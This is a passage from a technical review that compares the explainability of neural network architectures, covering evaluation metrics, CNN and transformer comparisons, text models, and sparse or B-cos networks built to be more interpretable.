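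In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how serious such problems are when a language model plays the part of the person. They replicated an earlier study, ConSim, on tasks such as guessing a person's profession from a short biography. The original model got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would agree with it 50% of the time. Even without explanations or examples of the model's behaviour, simulators agreed with it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes. Presumably both models found the same cases confusing.

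Explanations added little. Three of the four simulators improved slightly with them, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse. In one case, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "teeth" and "dentistry", yet both had an average score of 0.712.

ConSim hid the names of the classes so that a simulator would see only labels such as "Class 1" and could not solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that states only which class the model predicted. This reveals that Class 1 means "surgeon", and the explanation scored higher than every genuine method of the same kind. They recommend including such an empty explanation in every test and using more cases that the model gets wrong.

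### Which tests have the measures passed?

| Measure | Known answers | Random weights | Agreement and reliability | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a surrogate tree | – | – | – | Partly passed |
| Removal tests | Failed between models unless normalised | Depends on the metric | Metrics often disagree | Weak or negative link with utility |
| Placement, stability and brevity | – | Pointing game hardly reacts | Brevity metrics agree, perhaps wrongly | Weak link for brevity |
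| Automated interpretability | Beats shuffled descriptions on clean passages | Failed on large transformers | Poor across draws and texts | – |
| Machine interpretability | – | Passed on ResNet-50 | – | Passed for strong activity |

Surrogate trees have rarely been tested except with people. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, participants were less accurate when trees required more operations, which supports using tree height to measure effort. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* reports that people found its trees of visual concepts easier to interpret than a linear surrogate. This supports trees as a form of explanation, but the experiment did not test whether a network with a shorter tree is easier to understand.

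Most of these results concern ranking explanation methods on a fixed model. Ranking models requires more of a metric, because one could rank every method correctly on each network and still use a different scale for each, as plain AOPC does. Hesse and colleagues found that the methods that work on any network consistently scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and they take this as a sign that networks differ in explainability. Their birds provide a known answer for what each network responds to, but not for which network is more explainable. The order of the methods also changed between the two networks, so part of the difference may come from how well each method suits each network.

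Two experiments with people compare models. Slack and colleagues compared decision trees with small neural networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image models. The machine interpretability score later matched people's ranking of the nine models, but only for the strongest activity of single units. Neither experiment shows whether people can predict one large network's decisions better than another's.

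A researcher could also test a measure on networks trained to follow rules of known complexity, such as one loan network trained on data where only past defaults matter and another on data where six facts matter in combination. After training each with several seeds, the researcher would check whether the measure ranks the networks with the simpler rule as more explainable. The networks might not learn the intended rules, so the researcher would have to test that first.

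The experiment by Colin and colleagues could also compare models if each group of participants learned to predict a different network on the same images. Their three scenarios used different networks and different images, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the images. They estimate that evaluating one method in one scenario with 30 participants costs about $50. Ten architectures with three seeds each would make 30 trained models. Testing one explanation method on every model, with a second group per model that sees no explanations, would take 1,800 people and cost about $3,000.

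## Which architectures have scored higher, and do the rankings agree?

Testing dozens of networks with people is expensive, so most comparisons of standard architectures rely on automated scores. These comparisons differ on which architecture is the most explainable, and even within a single comparison, the top architecture often changes with the metric and the explanation method.

### Does the most accurate architecture score highest?

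Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared 12 networks trained on ImageNet, covering five convolutional architectures. Each architecture had one network trained normally and one trained robustly, which here meant only on adversarial examples. The other two networks were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of normal and adversarial images.

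They ran nine explanation methods on 2,000 photographs that both versions of an architecture classified correctly. They scored the heat maps with the pointing game, insertion, deletion and box overlap, a stricter test of placement. For box overlap, a program draws a box around the hot part of the map and divides the area this box shares with the labelled box by the total area the two boxes cover. The map passes if the result is above 0.5.

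They ranked the architectures by the median over the eight methods that work on all five, combining the normal and robust versions. The table gives these medians, with ranks in brackets. For deletion, lower is better.

| Architecture | Pointing game | Box overlap | Insertion | Deletion | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.4% (2) | 51.8% (1) | 0.56 (2) | 0.08 (4) | 2.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 86.1% (3) | 48.9% (2) | 0.50 (3) | 0.06 (3) | 2.75 |
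| DenseNet-161 | 86.6% (1) | 46.3% (4) | 0.64 (1) | 0.10 (5) | 2.75 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 83.9% (4) | 48.0% (3) | 0.42 (5) | 0.06 (2) | 3.50 |
| AlexNet | 79.9% (5) | 40.8% (5) | 0.44 (4) | 0.04 (1) | 3.75 |

DenseNet-161 was the most accurate architecture, at 77.1% with normal training, but it tied for second place in explainability with GoogLeNet, which was 69.8% accurate. Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that more accurate architectures do not necessarily have better explainability scores, and they recommend ResNet-50.

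The evidence for ranking ResNet-50 first is weaker than it looks in the table. Every architecture's ranks on insertion and deletion add up to 5, 6 or 7, so the two almost cancel out and the placement tests decide the order. On the pointing game, the top three architectures are within half a point of one another. The result also depends on using the median. Nourelahi and colleagues also publish each network's mean score, and if these means are averaged over the normal and robust versions, GoogLeNet comes first on both placement tests and first overall, with an average rank of 2.0. ResNet-50 ties with DenseNet-161 for third place, at 3.25. AlexNet comes last either way.

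The training method changed the scores about as much as architecture did. Robust training raised ResNet-50's mean box overlap by about seven points, from 46.1% to 53.3%. The best and worst of the five normally trained networks also differed by about seven points. Only one network was tested for each combination of architecture and training, so we can't tell how much of either gap is due to the random seed.

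Different architectures reach different accuracies when fully trained, so comparing finished networks cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of design. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, therefore scored networks at ten stages of training. They used VGG16, a plain stack of layers; ResNet50, which adds connections that skip layers; and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. They trained all three from scratch on subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each and scored the networks from three of these subsets. This gave 90 networks with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

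One study explained the networks' decisions with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activity down into recurring visual concepts and estimates how much each one contributes. Removing the concepts that CRAFT ranked highest had a larger effect as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate, both with and without retraining. The effect stayed small for VGG16 even as its accuracy improved, so accuracy alone can't explain the increase in the other two. A second measure of faithfulness, the correlation between attributions and changes in output, had no consistent trend for any of the three architectures.

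Other scores got worse as accuracy rose. CRAFT's explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny changed less when Göller and colleagues randomised the weights, which suggests that the explanations depended less on what the networks had learned. Grad-CAM's heat maps reacted more strongly to small changes in the image, especially for VGG16 and ResNet50. Göller and colleagues write in their introduction that both properties improved with training in the more complex architectures, but their detailed results show the opposite.

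The study supports the limited conclusion that the effect of accuracy depends on the metric and the architecture. Its 90 networks come from only nine training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 90 separately trained networks would.

### Scores that follow the network's confidence

Insertion and deletion scores both depend on the probability that a network gives its chosen class, regardless of how good the explanation is. Suppose one network starts at 0.9 and another at 0.5, but both respond to missing pixels in the same proportions. As successive quarters of the image are removed, each keeps 50%, 20%, 10% and 0% of its starting probability. As the pixels return, each regains 50%, 80%, 95% and 100% of it. Both of the first network's scores are then 1.8 times the second's, so it does better on insertion, where higher is better, and worse on deletion, where lower is better.

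| | Confident network (0.9) | Cautious network (0.5) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.10 | Cautious |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.41 | Confident |

Nourelahi and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Robust training makes a network less confident. The normal ResNet-50 gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. In all five architectures, the robust network did better on deletion and the normal one did better on insertion. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion had a rank correlation of 0.88. Insertion and deletion scores had a rank correlation of 0.86, so a heat map that does well on one will probably do badly on the other.

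A rough correction is to divide each network's score by its average confidence. The normal ResNet-50 then scores 0.82 on insertion and the robust one 0.89, which reverses their order. The insertion order also reverses in the other four architectures, and on deletion the robust network stays ahead in four of the five. The correction uses averages instead of correcting the score for each photograph, but it suggests that the normal networks led on insertion mainly because they were more confident. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either metric to compare networks whose confidence differs.

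Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, use a more careful correction:

corrected score = (*s* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

Here *s* is the insertion score, *t* is the network's average confidence on the original images and *b* is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. Normalised AOPC also accounts for how a network's decisions are spread over its inputs.

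### The same architecture under another explanation method

The ranking of architectures can change with the explanation method, because a method can suit one architecture better than another. Göller and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-Tiny had the most stable explanations with Grad-CAM and VGG16 by far the least stable, but that the order reversed completely with CRAFT. CRAFT's maps were much more stable overall, and the researchers attributed this to CRAFT averaging over several concepts, which smooths out small changes.

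Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested on a larger scale whether the explanation methods that work best on convolutional networks also work best on transformers. They used the pointing game to rank 13 methods on each of eight publicly available networks, with the same 1,000 photographs for each network. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer built for efficiency, it was only 0.17.

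Their results also let us rank the networks under each explanation method. The next table gives the share of the heat map that falls on the object's exact outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map. Attention is the transformer operation that lets parts of the image influence one another.

| Network | How it combines parts of the image | Plain gradients | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
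| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken copy | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a grid | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Simplified (linear) attention | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
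| EfficientViT-B2 | Simplified (linear) attention | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Of the eight networks, MaxViT-S ranks first with Grad-CAM but last with plain gradients, and EfficientViT-B2 ranks last with Grad-CAM but second with VarGrad. A researcher's conclusion about either network could therefore depend on which method they used.

Nishankar and colleagues traced some of these failures to particular parts of the networks. Grad-CAM builds its map from the network's last grid of features and assumes that each position in the grid still describes the matching part of the image. In EfficientViT, every position draws on the whole image. Its features were spread much more evenly than Swin-B's, and Grad-CAM's hottest point often missed the object. On EfficientViT-B2, that point fell inside the object's box 55% of the time, compared with 61% for a randomly chosen point. The low score therefore reflects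 Grad-CAM's assumption at least as much as EfficientViT's decisions.

Grad-CAM++ fails for a different reason. To set each channel's weight, it multiplies the positive gradient at each position by a fraction. In a transformer with attention over the whole image, the denominator of that fraction can come close to zero, making the result enormous and unpredictable. On ViT-B/16, its average maximum sensitivity was 17.2, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. A few extreme images caused most of this. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 photographs, the median was 2.0, but the highest value was 523. On Swin-B, where attention stays within windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

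The same method can give different scores on one network, because researchers have to choose which layer to apply it to. The obvious choice in a convolutional network is the last grid of features. In ViT-B/16 this grid receives no gradient, so Nishankar and colleagues used a slightly earlier point. Grad-CAM's maximum sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one software package and 0.27 with their own simpler version. The size of the last grid also matters. In Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S it has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image and the map can't follow an object's outline closely.

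Some methods work only on certain architectures. Two of the 13 trace the flow of attention, and Nishankar and colleagues could apply them only to ViT-B/16. Using each network's best method instead of the same method for all would therefore favour architectures for which researchers have developed good methods.

Nourelahi and colleagues found that the best explanation method for a network also depends on how the network was trained. Gradient-based maps were significantly better placed for robust networks than for normal ones, but Grad-CAM-type maps showed no significant difference. The best settings can also depend on training. For one method, which repeatedly adjusts a blurred mask to find the region that matters most, the best setting was 10 rounds for every robust network and 400 or 500 for the normal ones. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each network. The robust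 networks would probably have scored lower with the usual settings, which other researchers chose with normal networks in mind.

The evidence from Nishankar and colleagues mostly concerns placement and stability. They also measured faithfulness by correlating attributions with changes in output, but the scores were all close to zero and did not distinguish the methods. The test altered only 224 features at a time in images of about 50,000 pixels, so the effects may have been too small to detect. The benchmark also does not isolate the effect of architecture, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge, because the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million weights.

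### How much evidence a network needs

Most comparisons ask where a heat map points. Jiang and colleagues measured how a network puts evidence together, which affects what a good explanation of it could look like. They used 13 image networks of similar accuracy, from 74.5% to 82.1%, and 5,000 photographs. For each photograph and network they took these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into 49 patches, in a 7 by 7 grid, and blur all of them.
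2. Search for small sets of patches that, once restored, bring the probability of the network's chosen class to at least 90% of its value for the whole photograph. Keep only sets from which no patch can be spared.
3. Remove patches from each set, one at a time, and count the smaller sets that still give at least half of the original probability.

Suppose two networks both give a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a bird, and both need four patches to reach 0.85. The first network's probability drops to 0.75 if one patch is removed and to 0.60 if two are. All four sets of three patches and all six pairs stay above 0.45, so the count is ten. The second network's probability drops to 0.30 if any patch is removed, so its count is zero. Jiang and colleagues call the first network's behaviour compositional, because each patch adds something. They call a network disjunctive if it relies on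 small sets but can use any of several different ones.

| Network | Accuracy | Sets per photograph | Patches per set | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.5% | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 80.0% | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
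| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled | 81.6% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The transformers Swin-T and DeiT-S are far more compositional than the ordinary convolutional networks. Part of the gap comes from set size, since a set of eight patches contains 254 smaller sets and a set of five contains only 30. But ConvNeXt-T needs about as few patches as the newer ResNet50, and its count is still nine times as high.

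ConvNeXt-T is convolutional, so attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues therefore changed one part of the networks at a time. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, mattered most. ResNet uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, while most transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels together. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the count by 78% in versions of both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, and lowered the accuracy of each by only half a percentage point. With batch normalisation, a few channels dominated the last block of the network, which may be why losing a single patch did so much damage.

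Training had a similarly large effect. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, reduced DeiT-S's count from 2,408 to 468 when DeiT-S imitated a convolutional network. ResNet50 also changed noticeably under newer training methods, which alter the training images in more varied ways. The result of comparing transformers with convolutional networks can therefore depend on the normalisation and training recipe the researchers used.

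These are among the better-supported differences between architectures, because Jiang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three seeds per network. DeiT-S had an average count of 3,731 (standard deviation 1,257), and its distilled version had 432 (standard deviation 65). The order also stayed mostly the same when the patches were grey instead of blurred, but Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ResNet50's only from 297 to 234, so the ratio between them fell from about 24 to about 6.

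Jiang and colleagues leave open whether compositional behaviour is good or bad, and its effect on explainability is also unclear. A distilled transformer needs fewer patches, so a single explanation can be shorter. But LeViT-256 has more than twelve sufficient sets per photograph, so a reader who sees one heat map may think the network had only one reason. A disjunctive network also resembles the "or" model that Edin and colleagues used to criticise AOPC. Its output stays high while one sufficient set remains, so even a perfect explanation could get a low score on a removal test.

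Heat maps from one architecture are also unreliable for another. Jiang and colleagues made maps from one network and measured their confidence-corrected insertion scores on a second. Maps from VGG19 scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but maps from ConvNeXt-T scored only 0.65 on VGG19. The researchers suggest that the older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use.

### Text models

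Atanasova et al. (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared a convolutional network, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, whether a film review is positive, and whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. They trained each model on each task with five random seeds and applied nine variants of explanation methods.

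Two of their measures are most relevant to the choice of architecture. Agreement with people compares the highest-scoring words with words that people had marked. The removal test masks 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracks how well the model performs. A lower result on this test is better, because removing the highest-scoring words hurt performance more. The table gives the best result that any explanation method achieved for each model, averaged over the five seeds, along with the model's F1 score on the intact texts.

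| Task | Measure | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | F1 score | 76.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| | Agreement with people | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.624 |
| | Removal test (lower is better) | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Film reviews | F1 score | 77.3 | 56.7 | 85.6 |
| | Agreement with people | 0.125 | 0.110 | 0.193 |
| | Removal test (lower is better) | 49.0 | 35.9 | 49.1 |
| Tweets | F1 score | 73.0 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
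| | Agreement with people | 0.816 | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| | Removal test (lower is better) | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.0 |

BERT agreed best with people on two tasks and the convolutional network did on the third, but Atanasova and colleagues describe BERT as ahead throughout. On the removal test, the convolutional network came first on sentence pairs and tweets, and the LSTM on film reviews. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that explanation methods work better on small, simple networks than on large ones like BERT.

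Accuracy could also explain these results. The LSTM performed poorly on film reviews even with all the words in place, which made a low removal score easier to get. If we read the removal scores as the average remaining F1 score, dividing them by the starting F1 score roughly corrects for this. On film reviews, the LSTM's result becomes 63%, the same as the convolutional network's, and BERT's becomes 57%, the best of the three. BERT also moves narrowly into first place on tweets, and the convolutional network's lead over it on sentence pairs almost disappears. So the evidence that simpler text models have more faithful explanations is weak.

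Film reviews were hard for every explanation method. A random ranking of the words scored 49.3 on the removal test, about the same as the best explanations of BERT and the convolutional network. Training also hardly changed how well explanations of the LSTM agreed with people. One gradient-based method scored 0.110 on the trained LSTMs and 0.107 on LSTMs with random weights.

Atanasova and colleagues could not vary only the architecture, because BERT had already learned from a large body of text, while the other two models started with only pretrained word vectors. Text models have also changed a lot since 2020. None of the five studies covers state-space models, which read a sequence while updating a compact memory, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of the input through only some of their parts.

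### Do the rankings agree?

The table below puts these results together with earlier comparisons of architectures.

| Study | Models | Explanation method | Metric | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourelahi and colleagues | Five convolutional architectures | Eight methods | Average rank on four metrics | ResNet-50 (GoogLeNet if means replace medians) |
| | | Eight methods | Insertion | DenseNet-161 |
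| | | Eight methods | Deletion | AlexNet |
| Jiang and colleagues | 13 image networks | Sufficient sets of patches | Fewest patches | LeViT-256 |
| | | Sufficient sets of patches | Tolerance of missing patches | Swin-T |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Eight image networks | Grad-CAM | Share of map on the object | MaxViT-S |
| | | VarGrad | Share of map on the object | ResNet-50 |
| Göller and colleagues | VGG16, ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | Stability | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
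| | | Grad-CAM | Brevity | VGG16 |
| | | CRAFT | Stability | VGG16 |
| | | CRAFT | Dependence on the weights | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Convolutional, LSTM, BERT | Nine variants | Agreement with people | BERT on two tasks, convolutional on one |
| | | Nine variants | Removal of words | Convolutional on two tasks, LSTM on one |
| Arras and colleagues | Convolutional network, support vector machine | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Explanatory power | Convolutional, by one point |
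| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet | Labelled concepts | Number of concepts detected | ResNet |
| Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel | 835 image networks | Example images for each unit | Machine interpretability | GoogLeNet |
| Hesse and colleagues | VGG16, ResNet-50 | Methods that work on any network | Known parts of invented birds | VGG16 |

Many of these studies have few models in common, so their rankings are hard to compare directly, but some pairs of architectures recur. ResNet scores higher than GoogLeNet on the number of labelled concepts but lower on machine interpretability. In the two-choice task, people also found no model easier than GoogLeNet. The ranking by Nourelahi and colleagues depends on the kind of average used.

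Neither ResNet nor VGG consistently scores higher. ResNet has more concept detectors, but VGG16 scores higher on the invented birds. Göller and colleagues found that ResNet50 did better than VGG16 on removal tests with CRAFT and on stability with Grad-CAM, but worse on brevity with Grad-CAM and on stability with CRAFT. Jiang and colleagues found almost no difference between the older versions of the two in their patch counts.

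Some of these disagreements are legitimate, since a network can detect many labelled concepts and still have units that are hard to recognise. Others come from the measurement. Insertion and deletion put DenseNet-161 and AlexNet at opposite ends because DenseNet-161 is more confident. EfficientViT-B2 ranks last under Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM relies on a kind of feature map that EfficientViT does not have.

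Chance is a third source of disagreement, and few of the studies measured it. Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S with three seeds, and its count had a standard deviation of 1,257. The published version of DeiT-S had a count of 2,408, and PiT-S, another transformer of similar size, had 3,862. This gap is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between DeiT-S seeds, so it isn't clear evidence that PiT-S scores higher.

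## Can a network be built to be more explainable, and at what cost?

Researchers built the networks in these rankings for accuracy, and other researchers scored their explainability afterwards. Researchers can also aim for explainability from the start by changing the architecture or adding a constraint to training. Sun Jun's team retrained networks on hard-to-explain samples, and Fel and colleagues tested 1-Lipschitz networks. Others have gone further and tried to make a network's own calculations readable.

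### Transformers with few connections

A neuron in a loan network is easier to describe if it combines only income and debt than if it combines all twenty inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied this idea to language models by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and set the rest to zero, lowering the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

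To score the models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then measured the size of the circuit behind each task:

1. Treat each neuron, each attention channel and each place where a layer reads from or writes to the model's running total as a node. Treat each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge.
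2. Give every node a switch. A node that is off stays at its average activity, whatever the input.
3. Leave the weights alone and train the switches to do the task well with as few nodes on as possible.
4. Take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).
5. Count its edges, and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

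The geometric mean of n edge counts is the nth root of their product, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating. Circuits of 10, 40 and 250 edges have an ordinary average of 100 but a geometric mean of about 46.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The sparse models' circuits were also necessary for the tasks. When Gao and colleagues switched off only a circuit's few nodes, performance on its task fell severely.

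The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's parts have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so they also take part in other computations.

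Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did make more mistakes on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the explanation predicted errors that nobody had used to find it.

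### The price of sparse weights

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because the weights are spread over more neurons and each neuron has fewer connections. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

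Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else, including scattered nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this "a terrible cost" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. A loan network is tiny by comparison, so the extra computation might be practical for a bank.

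Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

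Gao and colleagues caution that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". Understanding each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's work, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple. They also tested how well circuits still worked after replacing each node's activity with an on-or-off signal, since an on-or-off node is easier to describe than one whose exact strength matters. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger.

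### Does the small circuit belong to the model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and only some of them did on the third. But Drori also found that searching for a small circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

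In one task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "when Rita ran" with "she", and about ten nodes were enough to do this. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsense, "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. Switching off most of a network changes the signals that reach the rest, so a search over thousands of switches can produce a behaviour that the full network never had. In a circuit for another task, one node was active on women's names, although in the full model it was active on men's.

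Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The sentences used to find the circuit always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those found only the second rule and got the same-gender sentences wrong.

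Drori blames the search for these failures, not the sparse training. Drori's search also differed from the one by Gao and colleagues in setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average activity, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that the averages would have been more faithful, but would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. So some of these failures may not apply to the original circuits, and the bracket circuit passed a test on the full model. Still, Drori's experience shows how trying to improve the score can lead to a worse explanation.

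### Describing single weights

The size of a circuit depends on the task that a researcher picks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this by trying to explain one weight at a time over ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule holds, and separately only where it does not:

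recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*₀) / (*L*_none − *L*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*L*_other − *L*₀) / (*L*_none − *L*₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

*L*₀ is the model's normal loss, *L*_none is the loss without the weight, *L*_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds, and *L*_other is the loss with it present only where the rule does not hold. If these losses are 2.000, 2.010, 2.002 and 2.009, recovery is 0.8, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule holds for at most half of the text. Without that limit, a rule that always holds would appear to succeed on recovery.

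The next table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

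The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a collection of stories but differ in sparsity. The rule predicts only when a weight matters, not what the weight does. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights, because they argue that a weight of zero needs no explanation, and conclude that most of a sparse model's weights are explainable. By that count, adding unused weights to a network would make it more explainable.

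### Few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons can be active, without restricting the weights. Their transformer has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and for every token only the eight most active neurons in a layer pass on a signal. They trained it and 34 other models on short children's stories. The other models had different widths and limits, and some had no limit.

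They scored the neurons by detection, the version of the automated interpretability score in which a language model predicts whether each new passage activates the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
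| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scores far above the dense model of the same width, so the limit on activity must account for most of the gain. The difference is much larger than the sampling error, which is about five points either way. But each score is based on 100 neurons, and all 35 models started from the same seed, so we can't tell how much another training run would change the result. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses three seeds for every level of sparsity.

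The cost is width. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to predict stories as well as the dense model with equal loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the 35 models:

loss ≈ 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the width in multiples of 256 neurons and *K* is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 therefore requires a model about 2.3 times as wide for the same loss. They hope that larger models will be able to make the same trade, but the formula comes from very small ones.

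They also traced single predictions to small sets of neurons, called circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 chosen neurons left on, the probability was still 95% of that value, and with only those 11 switched off, it fell to 20%. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits contain no attention heads, so they don't show how the model selects which earlier words to use.

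### Networks that produce their own attribution map

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed what a neuron computes, so that an image network's calculation also gives an attribution map. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum, which equals the length of the input *x* times the length of the weights *w* times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the input has exactly the same pattern as the weights and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of *w* at 1 and raises the cosine to a power *B*:

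B-cos(*x*; *w*) = ‖*x*‖ × |cos(*x*, *w*)|^*B* × sign of cos(*x*, *w*)

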